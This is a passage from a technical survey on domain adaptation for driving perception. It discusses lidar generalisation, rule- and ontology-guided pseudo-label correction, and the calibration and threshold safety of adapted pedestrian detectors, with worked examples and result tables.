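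*SS-DC* (2025) adapts the features instead, using labelled colour images from several conditions and unlabelled infrared images. It separates features shared by both kinds of image from those specific to one, and does not force the specific ones to match. This suits sensors that measure different things, because aligning all the features would also align colour with heat.

### Physical knowledge already in use

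Most of the methods for laser scanners depend on facts about the world that someone could write down, although these papers don't describe them as using an ontology.

| Knowledge | Use | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner's beam angles and field of view | Thinning dense scans to match a sparse scanner | The specifications are wrong or unknown |
| Average sizes of cars | Resizing labelled objects | Cyclists, in the Waymo-to-KITTI test |
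| Objects move continuously | Filling gaps in a track | The detectors never find the object |
| Objects keep their shape | Merging successive scans | Walking pedestrians |
| A pulse travels in a straight line to the first surface it hits | Marking the space in front of that surface as empty | Rain or fog reflects the pulse early |

*Robust LIDAR Sensor-to-Sensor Domain Generalization via Accumulated-Point Scene Completion* (Rist, Triess and colleagues, 2026) uses the last of these facts to prepare a network for scanners absent from its training data. The method merges the scans of a recording into one dense scene, keeping moving objects only from the current scan. The network receives a single scan and learns to label points throughout the dense scene, including points that must be empty because a pulse passed through them. It therefore has to learn about surfaces as well as the scanner's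 pattern of points.

Training this way raised the segmentation score from 45.0 to 52.5 mIoU for a move from nuScenes to Waymo and from 43.4 to 50.2 in the other direction. With the same set of classes, scores for all four moves to or from KITTI fell by 0.3 to 1.9 points. Rist and colleagues suspect that differences in the scenes matter more there than differences between scanners, since KITTI includes more highways and sparsely populated areas.

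## What can domain knowledge add to domain adaptation?

Engineers usually know things about the target domain that could help correct some of its wrong pseudo-labels. For example, they may know that the night recordings come from a district full of pedestrians. Such knowledge helps only if it is true in the target domain and specific enough to identify an error.

### Which knowledge survives a change of domain

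| Kind of knowledge | Example | From clear day to foggy night | From Britain to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | A bicyclist is a human who rides a bicycle | Holds | Holds |
| Exclusion | A traffic light is not both red and green | Holds | Holds |
| Spatial habit | Pedestrians are mostly on pavements | Mostly holds | Mostly holds |
| Spatial habit | Oncoming traffic is on the right | Holds | Reversed |
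| Class frequency | One road user in ten is a cyclist | May change | Probably changes |

*ROAD-Waymo*, by Khan, Teeti and colleagues, applies the labels of the Oxford dataset ROAD to videos from American cities. They adapted the 243 rules of ROAD-R into a list of 251 and used it to check the human labels. Four rounds of checks and corrections changed the labels of 6,276 tracked road users and left no violations. Rules written for Oxford were therefore still useful for finding labelling mistakes in American videos. But the final labels can't show that every rule is true in those cities, because the annotators revised the labels until they all complied.

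The class frequencies changed much more. The American videos have only 1.6 times as many frames as the British ones but about 30 times as many cars, and fewer cyclists. They also include more than 3,000 small vehicles and emergency vehicles, two classes that are absent from the British ones.

The wording of a spatial rule can determine whether it still holds in another country. Both datasets use the label "incoming lane" for the lane with oncoming traffic, whichever side it is on, so a rule about the incoming lane works in both countries, but a rule about the right half of the image does not.

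### Descriptions that German and Chinese road signs share

Road signs provide a direct test of knowledge that survives a change of domain. German and Chinese signs look different, but people can describe both by shape, colour and icon. *Learning Visual Models using a Knowledge Graph as a Trainer* (Monka, Halilaj and colleagues, 2021) describes these properties in a small ontology, written from published road sign standards without using any of the images. A program converts the ontology into a list of 300 numbers for each sign, so that signs with similar descriptions have similar numbers. The paper then trains a network to produce the sign's numbers from each German image.

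On Chinese signs, which it had never seen, the network trained with the ontology was 7.1 points more accurate than one with ordinary training. On German signs, the difference was only 0.8 points. When some labelled Chinese images were available, the ontology also raised accuracy over ordinary training, by 12.2 points with one image per class and by 5.9 points with all 4,165 training images.

Retraining on the Chinese images reduced accuracy on German signs from 96.9% to 60.7% for the network with the ontology and from 96.1% to 49.5% for the one without it. The ontology made the loss smaller, but a car that crossed back into Germany would still misread many signs.

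Part of the benefit may come from the training method. In a separate test, Monka and colleagues trained networks on photographs of everyday objects and tested them on sketches. Ordinary training gave 12.3% accuracy. A similar method without outside knowledge gave 22.3%, using numbers derived from ordinary text gave 24.3%, and using numbers from a hand-built graph of word meanings gave 27.7%. About two thirds of the total gain therefore required no outside knowledge. On road signs, however, the method without outside knowledge did far worse than the one with the ontology.

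*Robust Visual Representation Learning with Multi-modal Prior Knowledge for Image Classification* (2024) uses a similar hierarchy for German, Chinese and Russian signs. Neither approach needs unlabelled images from the new country, and both classify signs instead of finding them in a street scene.

### Correcting pseudo-labels with class shares

Knowledge about class frequencies in one domain rarely holds in another, so engineers have to obtain it for each target domain. It is valuable under label shift, where perfectly aligned features force errors in at least one domain. Sun, Lu and Ling (2022) use it to correct pseudo-labels in *Prior Knowledge Guided Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, and call the approach Knowledge-guided Unsupervised Domain Adaptation.

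The engineers can state bounds on a class's share of the target images, such as "between 10% and 30% show pedestrians", or an order, such as "there are more cars than cyclists". The method then works as follows:

1. The current model gives each target image a probability for every class.
2. A solver chooses one label per image so that the chosen labels have the highest total probability while every class share stays within its bounds.
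3. The program takes each image whose label the solver changed and finds the most similar image among those whose labels stayed the same. It requires the two to have the same label.
4. The solver runs again with this extra requirement, and the model trains on the resulting labels.

Step 2 is an optimisation problem:

Maximise Σᵢ Σ_c Lᵢ_c · Pᵢ_c

subject to Σ_c Lᵢ_c = 1 for every image and n·ν_c ≤ Σᵢ Lᵢ_c ≤ n·μ_c for every class

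Here Pᵢ_c is the model's probability that image i belongs to class c. Lᵢ_c is 1 if the solver gives the image that label and 0 otherwise, n is the number of images, and ν_c and μ_c are the smallest and largest permitted shares for class c. Without the bounds, each image would get its most probable class, which is its ordinary pseudo-label.

Suppose a night detector has cut ten crops from its images, and the program must label each one "pedestrian" or "other". The model predicts only one pedestrian, but the engineers have stated that at least 30% of the crops are pedestrians.

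| Crop | Probability of pedestrian | Ordinary label | Cost of switching to "pedestrian" | Corrected label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | Pedestrian | – | Pedestrian |
| 2 | 0.45 | Other | 0.10 | Pedestrian |
| 3 | 0.40 | Other | 0.20 | Pedestrian |
| 4 | 0.30 | Other | 0.40 | Other |
| 5 | 0.20 | Other | 0.60 | Other |
| 6–10 | 0.15 or less | Other | 0.70 or more | Other |

Crop 2 has a probability of 0.55 for "other" and 0.45 for "pedestrian", so switching its label lowers the total by 0.10. The solver has to label two more crops as pedestrians, and it picks crops 2 and 3 because switching them lowers the total least. If the first three crops are the pedestrians, the share of correct labels rises from 80% to 100%.

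If the true share is 10% and only crop 1 shows a pedestrian, the same correction does harm. All ten labels were right before it, but now two of the three crops labelled "pedestrian" show something else, such as a litter bin. A model that learns from them may cause needless braking. A maximum that is too low is more dangerous. If the model had correctly found three pedestrians and the engineers had stated a maximum of 10%, the solver would relabel two of them as "other".

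Even a correct bound can make the labels worse, because it constrains the number of pedestrians but not which crops show them. If the three pedestrians were in crops 1, 6 and 9, the solver would still switch crops 2 and 3, raising the number of wrong labels from two to four.

The comparison with similar images in step 3 can prevent some of these mistakes. Suppose crop 2 most resembles crop 1, and crop 3 most resembles crop 5. Labelling crop 3 as a pedestrian now means labelling crop 5 as one too, for a total penalty of 0.80. The solver therefore chooses crop 4 instead, with a penalty of 0.40.

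### The soft form

Bounds can contradict each other. If three classes must each make up at least 40% of the images, no set of labels is possible and the solver stops without an answer. Sun, Lu and Ling therefore turn the bounds into soft constraints:

Maximise Σᵢ Σ_c Lᵢ_c · Pᵢ_c − M · Σ_c (shortfall_c + excess_c)

The shortfall is how many labels a class is below its minimum, and the excess is how many it is above its maximum. M is the penalty for each missing or extra label. In the example, with M = 0.15, the solver would switch crop 2, at a loss of 0.10, but not crop 3, at a loss of 0.20. With any M above 0.20, it would switch both.

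A low M would therefore limit the damage from a wrong bound, but Sun, Lu and Ling set M to ten times the number of images, so the solver satisfies the bounds whenever it can. This setting protects against contradictory bounds but not against wrong ones.

### What knowing the class shares achieved

They added the correction to SHOT, a method that adapts a classifier without using the source images, and tested it on four benchmarks. Office and Office-Home contain pictures of everyday objects from different sources, such as product pages and webcams. VisDA-2017 tests adaptation from computer-generated images to real ones, and DomainNet covers four styles, including sketches and photographs. A fifth test used a version of Office-Home in which classes that are common in the source are rare in the target. The scores are classification accuracies in percent.

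| Test | SHOT alone | Exact shares | Within 10% | Within 50% | Within 100% | Order only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 88.6 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 89.2 | 89.1 | 90.5 |
| Office-Home | 71.8 | 73.9 | 73.7 | 72.6 | 72.2 | 73.3 |
| Office-Home, unbalanced | 63.2 | 66.6 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 64.0 | 66.2 |
| VisDA-2017 | 82.9 | 86.1 | 85.8 | 83.9 | 83.0 | 83.6 |
| DomainNet | 79.1 | 81.0 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 79.0 | 79.9 |

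"Within 50%" means that a class with a true share of 20% has bounds of 10% and 30%. Knowing the exact shares added 1.9 to 3.4 points, but most of that gain disappeared with bounds this wide. Even wider bounds lowered the score on VisDA-2017 to 82.6, slightly below SHOT alone. Knowing only the order of the classes, from most to least common, worked almost as well as knowing the exact shares on three of the five tests, which is encouraging because an order is much easier to obtain.

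The largest gain came when only 25 of the 65 source classes occurred in the target. Exact shares, which include zeros for the 40 absent classes, raised accuracy from 79.3% to 86.8%. The results were weaker with a second adaptation method, DINE. On Office-Home, exact shares raised its accuracy from 69.7% to 71.4%, but bounds within 100% lowered it to 68.7%, partly because the combined system used a less effective way of smoothing the labels.

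Sun, Lu and Ling calculated the class shares from the true labels of the target's training images, which engineers would not have in practice. The method still outperformed SHOT when they added moderate random errors to the shares. They also estimated the shares for VisDA-2017 from 0.5% of the target labels. The estimates were off by 15.5% on average and by 47.5% for the worst class, but accuracy was still 84.1%. Engineers who label such a sample could also train on it directly, and a model trained that way would be a fairer comparison than SHOT, which uses no target labels.

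Random errors partly cancel out across classes, but an engineer who used daytime counts for a night-time target might overestimate pedestrians in every batch, as in the harmful version of the ten-crop example.

On VisDA-2017, the most precise knowledge (exact shares) gave the best average accuracy but not the best accuracy on people. Accuracy for the class "person" was 80.3% with SHOT alone, 82.5% with exact shares and 86.2% with bounds within 50%.

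All these tests use classification, where every image shows one object and needs one label. A detector also determines how many boxes there are, so it could reach a pedestrian share of 30% by dropping boxes around cars. Using an expected number of pedestrians per hour of driving instead of a share would avoid this problem.

In *Refined Pseudo labeling for Source-free Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2023) address class imbalance in a detector without using outside knowledge. They argue that a single confidence threshold for all classes biases the pseudo-labels, so they estimate a separate threshold for each class. Engineers with reliable pedestrian counts could use them to check or adjust such thresholds.

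### Two rules for off-road driving

Knowledge about the target can also take the form of spatial rules. In *Domain-Adaptive Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation from Urban to Off-road Scenes*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a network on laser scans of city streets and tested it on tracks through open country. The network labels each point as road, obstacle or neutral area, meaning ground that is passable but harder to drive on than a road.

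They first improved the network's training, for example by adjusting all scans to the same ground height. They then added two rules that apply only when the finished network is in use:

- Roads are far from obstacles.
- Roads are continuous and low.

To apply the first rule, the program divides the ground into 20 cm squares and marks a square as an obstacle if the heights of its points differ by more than 15 cm. It treats points far from any marked square as likely road. For these points, it sets the network's internal features that matter most for recognising roads to their average values for road points. The network then classifies the points as usual. The second rule removes some of the points that the first one wrongly selects.

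The scores show the overlap with the correct regions, from 0 to 1.

| Method | Obstacle | Road | Neutral area | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSMix, trained with unlabelled off-road scans | 0.757 | 0.101 | 0.331 | 0.397 |
| PVKD, no adaptation | 0.759 | 0.584 | 0.376 | 0.573 |
| Xu and colleagues, no rules | 0.815 | 0.170 | 0.442 | 0.476 |
| With the first rule | 0.805 | 0.629 | 0.493 | 0.642 |
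| With both rules | 0.812 | 0.652 | 0.493 | 0.652 |

The rules raised the road score from 0.170 to 0.652, a much larger effect than any rule had on ROAD-R. But PVKD, an ordinary network without these rules, reached 0.584. The rules also did not help separate ground from obstacles. When Xu and colleagues counted road and neutral area as one class, the overlap was 0.779 without the rules and 0.778 with them.

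The rules therefore mainly helped the network divide open ground into road and neutral area. That boundary is often unclear off-road, and Xu and colleagues drew the road labels themselves, so their rules may partly describe how they labelled the scans. The small drop in the obstacle score matters more for safety, because it can mean that the network labels part of an obstacle as road.

The rule "roads are far from obstacles" is also false in a narrow street with parked cars on both sides. It helped because it described the target domain, even though it didn't hold in the source domain. A list of only those rules that are true everywhere would have left it out.

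Xu and colleagues call their approach domain adaptation, but they did not train on any off-road scans, labelled or unlabelled. CoSMix, which did, scored lower than their network with rules in all three classes. The networks and training also differed, so this doesn't show that rules can replace unlabelled data.

### Using an ontology to decide what to transfer

An engineer may not know which parts of the source's knowledge still apply. Lécué, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Transfer Learning with Semantic Reasoning*, use ontologies to work this out. They describe both domains in OWL, and a reasoner derives the facts that follow from each description. A program then calculates three measures:

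- Variability is the proportion of derived facts that differ between the domains.
- Transferability is the improvement in target predictions when a source fact is added.
- Consistency records whether a source fact contradicts the target's ontology.

In one example, the Irish ontology implies that a certain type of road is clear if it adjoins a moderately busy road, while the British ontology implies that the same type of road is disrupted. Both ontologies state that no road can be clear and disrupted at once, so the reasoner finds a contradiction when the program transfers the Irish conclusion. A learning algorithm uses the three measures as inputs and gradually reduces the weight of source facts that lead to wrong predictions in the target.

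Lécué and colleagues tested the idea on forecasts, not images. The table shows accuracy for one standard learning algorithm with transfer.

| Source and target | No ontology | Mostly consistent facts | Mostly inconsistent facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality, Beijing to Hangzhou | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Bus delays in London to traffic in Dublin | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| Bus delays in London to air quality in Beijing | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.34 |

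In two of the three cases, transferring mostly inconsistent facts gave much worse forecasts than using no ontology. Accuracy was highest when about 70% to 90% of the transferred facts were consistent, so keeping some contradictions worked better than removing them all.

Some of the gain came from describing the data better rather than from transfer. For air quality in Beijing, the ontology raised accuracy from 0.61 to 0.73 without any London data. Measuring transferability requires labelled target data, so the engineers in the running example could not use the whole method. They could still use the consistency check to find source rules that contradict what they know about the target, such as which side oncoming traffic is on.

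### When the datasets use different classes

Adaptation methods usually assume that source and target have the same classes, as Lavoie and colleagues do when they define the problem, but the classes in real datasets often differ. *TACS* (2021) describes targets with new classes, finer classes and classes that only partly overlap the source's. For example, the target may divide what the source labels "car" into "car" and "truck", as *Cross-Domain Semantic Segmentation on Inconsistent Taxonomy using VLMs* (2024) explains. Earlier studies often avoided the problem by testing only the source's classes.

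Sun, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *DynAlign*, adapt a segmentation network to a new set of classes without target labels. The source is GTA, a set of video-game street scenes with 19 classes. The targets are Mapillary Vistas, with 45 classes from streets around the world, and IDD, with 24 classes from Indian roads. The method has five steps:

1. An ordinary adaptation method, HRDA, trains a network on labelled game images and unlabelled target images. This network knows only the 19 source classes.
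2. A language model lists the target classes that each source class could correspond to. "Road", for example, could become road, pavement, kerb or lane marking.
3. The language model also adds more specific names, such as "footbridge" for "bridge".
4. SAM, the model that outlines objects, divides each target image into regions, and each region takes the source class that HRDA gave to most of its pixels.
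5. CLIP, which compares images with text, chooses the best match from that source class's list. The new label replaces the old one if CLIP's confidence is above 0.5.

The mapping in step 2 serves the same purpose as subclass axioms in an ontology, but it is written by a language model and can also include unrelated new classes. The table compares DynAlign's mIoU, on a 100-point scale, with that of HRDA and of Grounded-SAM, a general model that finds objects from their names.

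| Method | Mapillary, shared classes | Mapillary, new classes | IDD, shared classes | IDD, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRDA | 65.8 | – | 61.3 | – |
| Grounded-SAM | 43.0 | 18.3 | 37.2 | 14.1 |
| DynAlign | 62.4 | 19.6 | 50.9 | 18.1 |

DynAlign can label classes that HRDA can't, but its scores for them are low. On Mapillary, they are only 1.3 points above Grounded-SAM's. DynAlign also scored lower than HRDA on the shared classes, by 3.4 points in Mapillary and 10.4 in IDD. Engineers who need only the original classes would do better to keep HRDA.

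The more specific names in step 3 added 1.1 points on Mapillary and 1.8 on IDD, while giving CLIP a wider view around each region added 7.3 and 3.7. Replacing GPT-4 with Llama, another language model, slightly raised the Mapillary score, so the method doesn't seem to depend on one model's knowledge.

The mapping can also preserve an early mistake. If HRDA labels a pedestrian at night as road, CLIP can choose only from the classes listed under "road". Unless that list includes pedestrians, the later steps can't correct the error.

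### Rules, unlabelled images and a new domain together

Literature searches found no study that combines explicit rules, unlabelled images and a change of domain in one detector. Several come close, but each lacks at least one of the three.

| Study | Knowledge | Unlabelled images or scans | Change of domain | Task | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicDiag | Class tree | Yes | No | Segmentation | mIoU |
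| Sun, Lu and Ling | Class shares | Yes | Yes | Classification | Accuracy |
| DynAlign | Class mapping | Yes | Yes | Segmentation | mIoU |
| Xu and colleagues | Two road rules | No | Yes | Segmentation | Overlap |

*Weakly Supervised Knowledge Transfer with Probabilistic Logical Reasoning for Object Detection* (Oldenhof, Moreau and colleagues, 2023) uses logic to adapt a detector to a new domain where the images have only weak labels. Its method, ProbKT, learns from a statement about each image, such as "three cubes, one cylinder and two spheres", so the target images don't need bounding boxes. The loss has the same form as the semantic loss, with the statement in place of the rules.

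Suppose a night image comes with the statement "at least one pedestrian", and the detector gives two boxes pedestrian scores of 0.3 and 0.2. If the scores are independent, the probability that the statement is true is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, so the loss is −log 0.44, or about 0.82. Training raises both scores, the higher one slightly faster. A detector can satisfy ROAD-R's rules by reporting nothing, but this loss penalises missed pedestrians. However, a person or some other source must first establish that the image contains a pedestrian.

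After this training, ProbKT labels the target images itself and keeps only those whose labels agree with the statements about them. It then retrains the whole detector on these images and can repeat the process.

| Target images | Statement | Correct counts before | Correct counts after | mAP before | mAP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shapes | Number of each shape | 0% | 97.5% | 58.6 | 85.6 |
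| Simple shapes | Range for each shape | 0% | 97.1% | 58.6 | 83.8 |
| Handwritten digits | Sum of the digits | 29.2% | 90.2% | 63.2 | 78.6 |
| Molecules | Number of each atom | 59.2% | 94.2% | 56.8 | 28.9 |

A count is correct only if the detector finds the right number of every class in the image. The initial 0% for shapes is misleading because the source images contained no cubes, so the detector couldn't recognise them. Ranges worked almost as well as exact numbers and are quicker for people to provide.

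On molecules, the detector counted atoms much better after training, but its mAP fell by half, which Oldenhof and colleagues attribute to the very small boxes. At an overlap threshold of 0.5, mAP rose from 78.5 to 82.9, so the detector still found the atoms but placed their boxes less precisely. The statements could not correct this because they contain no information about position.

ROAD++, which Khan and colleagues made by combining ROAD and ROAD-Waymo, has everything needed for a test on real roads. A detector trained on Oxford videos scored an mAP of 24.1 for road users in Oxford but only 5.3 in the American cities. A detector trained on American labels scored 15.4 in those cities. In a separate adaptation test, adversarial feature alignment with unlabelled American videos helped only slightly, perhaps partly because class frequencies differ so much between the two datasets.

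Khan and colleagues also tested rule penalties, but not together with adaptation. To test the combination, researchers could train four detectors on labelled Oxford videos: one on those videos alone, one with added pseudo-labels on the American videos, one with added rule penalties on the American videos, and one with both. A fifth detector with scrambled rules would show whether the content of the rules matters. For safety, the main result would be each detector's miss rate on American pedestrians, at a threshold fixed before the test.

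## Do adapted detectors keep their safety properties?

Most studies of adapted detectors report mAP, so the evidence on other safety properties is patchy. Some comes from image classifiers and segmentation networks, and some from detectors used in new conditions without adaptation. These results show which properties can get worse while the main score improves, but they can't establish how an adapted detector will behave at night.

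### Misses at the operating threshold

Adaptation changes a detector's scores, so the old threshold may no longer suit them. Suppose that before adaptation, a detector scores six of ten night-time pedestrians above its threshold of 0.5 but ranks several lamp posts among them. After adaptation, it ranks nine of the ten above every lamp post, but scores only five above 0.5. Its average precision has risen, but so has its miss rate, from 40% to 50%.

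The study of the bicycle-mounted scanner counted misses at a fixed threshold, but most adaptation studies don't. The evidence is better for detectors that haven't been adapted. Taylor and colleagues summarise an experiment by Oksuz and colleagues, who tuned a detector's thresholds on one driving dataset and tested it on another. The detector missed 58.1% of the objects in the second dataset, but only 13.2% of the boxes it reported were wrong, so an engineer who checked only those boxes would have thought it fairly reliable.

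Adaptation can also turn hits into misses by moving the boxes. Deshmukh and colleagues point out that a detector uses the same internal features to classify an object and to place its box, so aligning the features to improve one can harm the other. If the overlap between a pedestrian's predicted and true boxes falls from 0.55 to 0.45, the detection counts as both a miss and a false alarm under the usual threshold of 0.5. This failure is less serious than having no box, because the car still receives one in roughly the right place.

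Taylor and colleagues measured the night-time misses and false alarms of a frozen detector. They also tried DA-Detect, an adapted detector with a published mAP of 42.3 on artificial fog, up from 23.4 without adaptation. On real fog, it scored 20.4, compared with 21.4 for the comparison model. This was one reason they left the detector unchanged and adjusted only the threshold.

### Conformal risk control

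They set the threshold with conformal risk control, a method that keeps the expected share of missed objects within a chosen limit. It needs n labelled images from the condition in question. For image i, the loss Lᵢ(τ) is the share of objects that have no matching box with a score of at least τ, and R̂(τ) is the average loss over the n images. The chosen threshold is:

τ̂ = max { τ : (n / (n + 1)) · R̂(τ) + 1 / (n + 1) ≤ α }

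Here α is the limit, such as 20%. The added 1/(n + 1) accounts for the worst case on the next image, in which the detector misses every object.

Suppose engineers have labelled 99 night images and want to miss at most 20% of objects.

| Threshold | Average loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 34% | 34.7% |
| 0.30 | 26% | 26.7% |
| 0.10 | 19% | 19.8% |
| 0.05 | 15% | 15.9% |

The chosen threshold would be 0.10, the highest of these with a corrected loss of 20% or less. With only 19 images, a threshold would need an average loss of 15.8% or less to qualify, and with fewer than four, no threshold could.

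The expected loss on the next image is then at most α, provided that the next image and the n calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the n + 1 images is equally probable. The next image is therefore no more likely to be hard than any of the others, so its expected loss is the average over all n + 1 images. The formula keeps this average at or below α even if the next image has the largest possible loss. The proof also requires that lowering the threshold never increases the loss.

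On a small set of bad-weather photographs, Taylor and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of weather. The detector then missed between 18.8% and 19.4% of objects in every condition, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. With a single threshold for all weather, it exceeded the 20% limit on missed objects in fog in 98% of 200 random splits of the images.

The guarantee holds only for the average over images and over all objects. If every image contains nine cars and one pedestrian, a detector that finds every car and misses every pedestrian has a loss of only 10%. Pedestrians therefore need a separate loss limit.

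The guarantee also places no limit on false alarms. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) includes an image in which the system reports the moon as a kite. The error doesn't count against the guarantee, because the system found every real object.

A lower threshold also cannot recover an object that has no box at any score. Taylor and colleagues found that 11 to 18% of objects had no such box, so no threshold could have met a 10% limit on missed objects. Only a different detector could find those objects, which is a good reason to adapt one even though adaptation causes problems for the threshold.

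### Why the threshold has to be set again

Clear-day and night images are not exchangeable. Conformal risk control still gives a bound when the conditions differ, but the bound grows with the distance between the two image distributions. That distance is unknown in practice, and for day and night it may be so large that the bound exceeds 100%. Adding some fog images to the calibration set doesn't solve the problem, because fog lasts for minutes or hours, so a car in fog encounters a long run of hard images instead of an occasional one.

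Retraining the detector also cancels the guarantee, because the losses in the formula come from the old version. The engineers have to run the new detector on labelled images from the new condition and choose the threshold again. They can reuse an earlier calibration set only if the new detector did not train on it and nobody used it to choose between versions. The running example has no night labels to reuse.

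Pseudo-labels are not a safe substitute for human labels when calibrating a detector's threshold. Suppose a night test contains 100 pedestrians and the teacher model finds 70. The engineers set the threshold so that the student model finds 80% of these, which is 56, and the calibration appears to meet a 20% limit on misses. If the student finds none of the other 30, its real miss rate is 44%.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested what happens when engineers reuse an uncertainty threshold in another condition or with another detector. They used groups of four separately trained networks to detect cars in laser scans. A group rejects a box if its uncertainty is above the threshold. One measure of uncertainty is how much the networks' boxes disagree. The limit here is on the share of wrong boxes among the accepted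 ones, averaged over frames.

The threshold was chosen in clear weather to keep the share of accepted boxes that were wrong within 10%. That share was about 9% in clear weather and 17% in rain. Patel and Jung also calculated AUROC, which measures how well uncertainty separates right boxes from wrong ones across all thresholds. It rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, so it did not reflect the higher error rate in rain.

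Patel and Jung took an uncertainty threshold from a detector trained and tested on nuScenes, where it let through 8% of the wrong boxes, and used it with a detector trained and tested on KITTI, where it let through about 25%. The KITTI detector's uncertainty separated right from wrong boxes better (0.905 against 0.749), but its values were lower overall, so the threshold was too lenient. An adapted detector could likewise separate right from wrong boxes better than before and still need a different threshold.

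Some thresholds met a 1% limit on wrong boxes after the move because they discarded most of the cars the system had found. They accepted at most 29% of the correct boxes. Patel and Jung therefore recommend a separate limit on missed objects.

### How many recordings a new threshold needs

They also worked out the minimum amount of data for showing that a threshold meets a limit. Suppose each recording either contains a failure or doesn't, and the true failure rate is just above α. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent recordings is then about (1 − α)ⁿ. For this chance to be at most δ, the engineers need:

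n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

Patel and Jung allow an error probability of 5% when choosing the threshold and 2.5% when testing it on separate data. The same formula applies to a limit on misses.

| Limit | Recordings to choose the threshold | Recordings to test it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 17 |
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 1% | 299 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 |

These numbers apply to a detector that makes no errors on the data, and any error raises them. Each condition, such as night or fog, would require its own full set.

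The recordings have to be independent, but successive frames of one drive are not. In nuScenes, labelled frames are half a second apart and show the same cars from almost the same place. Patel and Jung's tests gave a definite answer in 168 of 240 cases when they counted each frame as independent, but in only 5 when they counted each recording once. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 frames but only 150 recordings, of which 24 show rain by day. A few night drives could therefore supply thousands of labelled images and still be too few to justify a strict limit.

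### How confidence goes wrong

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that are right:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 90%, and 80% of them are right. The other 400 have an average confidence of 60%, and 45% are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 12 percentage points.

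Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest score, while confidence depends on how far that score is ahead of the others. A network that gives "pedestrian" a raw score of 2 and "background" a raw score of 0 is 88% confident in "pedestrian". If training doubles both scores, its confidence rises to 98% but its prediction stays the same.

Self-training tends to increase overconfidence, even when it improves accuracy. A pseudo-label marks one class as certain, and the student minimizes its loss by giving that class a probability of 100%, even if the label is wrong. Suppose a network is right on 60% of night pixels with an average confidence of 80%. After self-training, it might be right on 75% with an average confidence of 96%. It is now much more accurate, but its overconfidence has grown from 20 to 21 points.

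Test-time methods that reward confident predictions can do more damage. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) examines one such method, TENT, on small photographs with added noise. The calibration error tripled as TENT adapted the classifier, and kept rising even though the noise stayed the same.

Confidence can also be too low. Taylor and colleagues trained a model to estimate the probability that each of their detector's boxes contains a real object. If engineers accept λ false alarms to avoid one miss, keeping a box with probability p adds 1 − p false alarms on average, while dropping it adds p misses, equivalent to λp false alarms. They should therefore keep the box when p ≥ 1/(1 + λ), or 9.1% for λ = 10. The estimates were almost perfectly calibrated on new images from the same driving dataset. In real fog, about 17% of the boxes with estimates near 9.1% contained real objects,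 so the rule would discard some boxes that were worth keeping, and these could contain people.

### Recalibration without target labels

The standard remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all raw scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. With T = 2, the 88% confidence above becomes 73%. Engineers choose the T that gives the true labels of a validation set the highest probability. A T chosen using clear-day labels corrects the detector's overconfidence on clear days, which may be small. To find the right T for night, engineers need to know how often the detector is wrong at night.

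Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DA-Cal*, try to learn the temperatures without target labels, for segmentation networks that adapt by self-training. They add a small temperature network, and each round of training has four steps:

1. The temperature network takes an image and the segmentation network's raw scores, and outputs a temperature for every pixel.
2. The program uses these temperatures to produce soft pseudo-labels, which give every class a probability. It trains a temporary copy of the student on them for one step.
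3. It tests the copy on images that combine labelled source regions with pseudo-labelled target regions, and adjusts the temperature network to reduce the copy's errors.
4. It trains the real student on the source labels, the ordinary pseudo-labels and the soft ones.

Well-calibrated soft labels should make good training data. If a network is 60% confident that each of many pixels shows a pedestrian, and 60% of them do, the soft labels match the true labels on average. Li and colleagues present this as a proof that soft and ordinary pseudo-labels are equivalent, but their calculation averages over the true labels, not over ordinary pseudo-labels, which would mark all of these pixels as pedestrians.

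The table shows the calibration error, in percent, when the domain shifts from Cityscapes to ACDC's real images of fog, night, rain and snow. DACS and DAFormer are self-training methods, like MIC.

| Network | DACS | DAFormer | MIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 44.3 | 32.7 | 25.8 |
| Adapted | 32.5 | 22.8 | 18.9 |
| Adapted, temperature from source labels | 28.1 | 20.2 | 15.7 |
| Adapted with DA-Cal | 18.7 | 12.2 | 10.6 |
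| Trained on target labels | 18.4 | 12.6 | 8.8 |

Adaptation improved calibration in all three cases, but the calibration error was still about twice that of a network trained on target labels. Source labels closed only part of this gap, while DA-Cal closed most of it. DA-Cal also raised accuracy slightly. When DAFormer was adapted from video-game images to Cityscapes, adding DA-Cal raised its mIoU from 68.3 to 69.4 and reduced its calibration error from 12.6% to 5.8%.

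A related test shows that calibration can improve while accuracy falls. When Li and colleagues trained DAFormer only on uncalibrated soft labels, its calibration error fell to 8.6%, but its mIoU dropped by 7 points.

Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, takes a simpler approach to image classifiers that have already been adapted. The method first estimates the classifier's overall accuracy in the target. One way to do this is to blur, crop and otherwise alter the labelled source images, record how accuracy falls as they become less like the originals, and extend that trend to the target images. The method then scales down the source accuracy of every confidence bin by the same ratio. If overall accuracy is 90% in the source and an estimated 60% in the target, a bin that is 96% accurate in the source is estimated to be 64% accurate in the target. Finally, the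 method chooses the temperature that brings the target confidences closest to these estimates.

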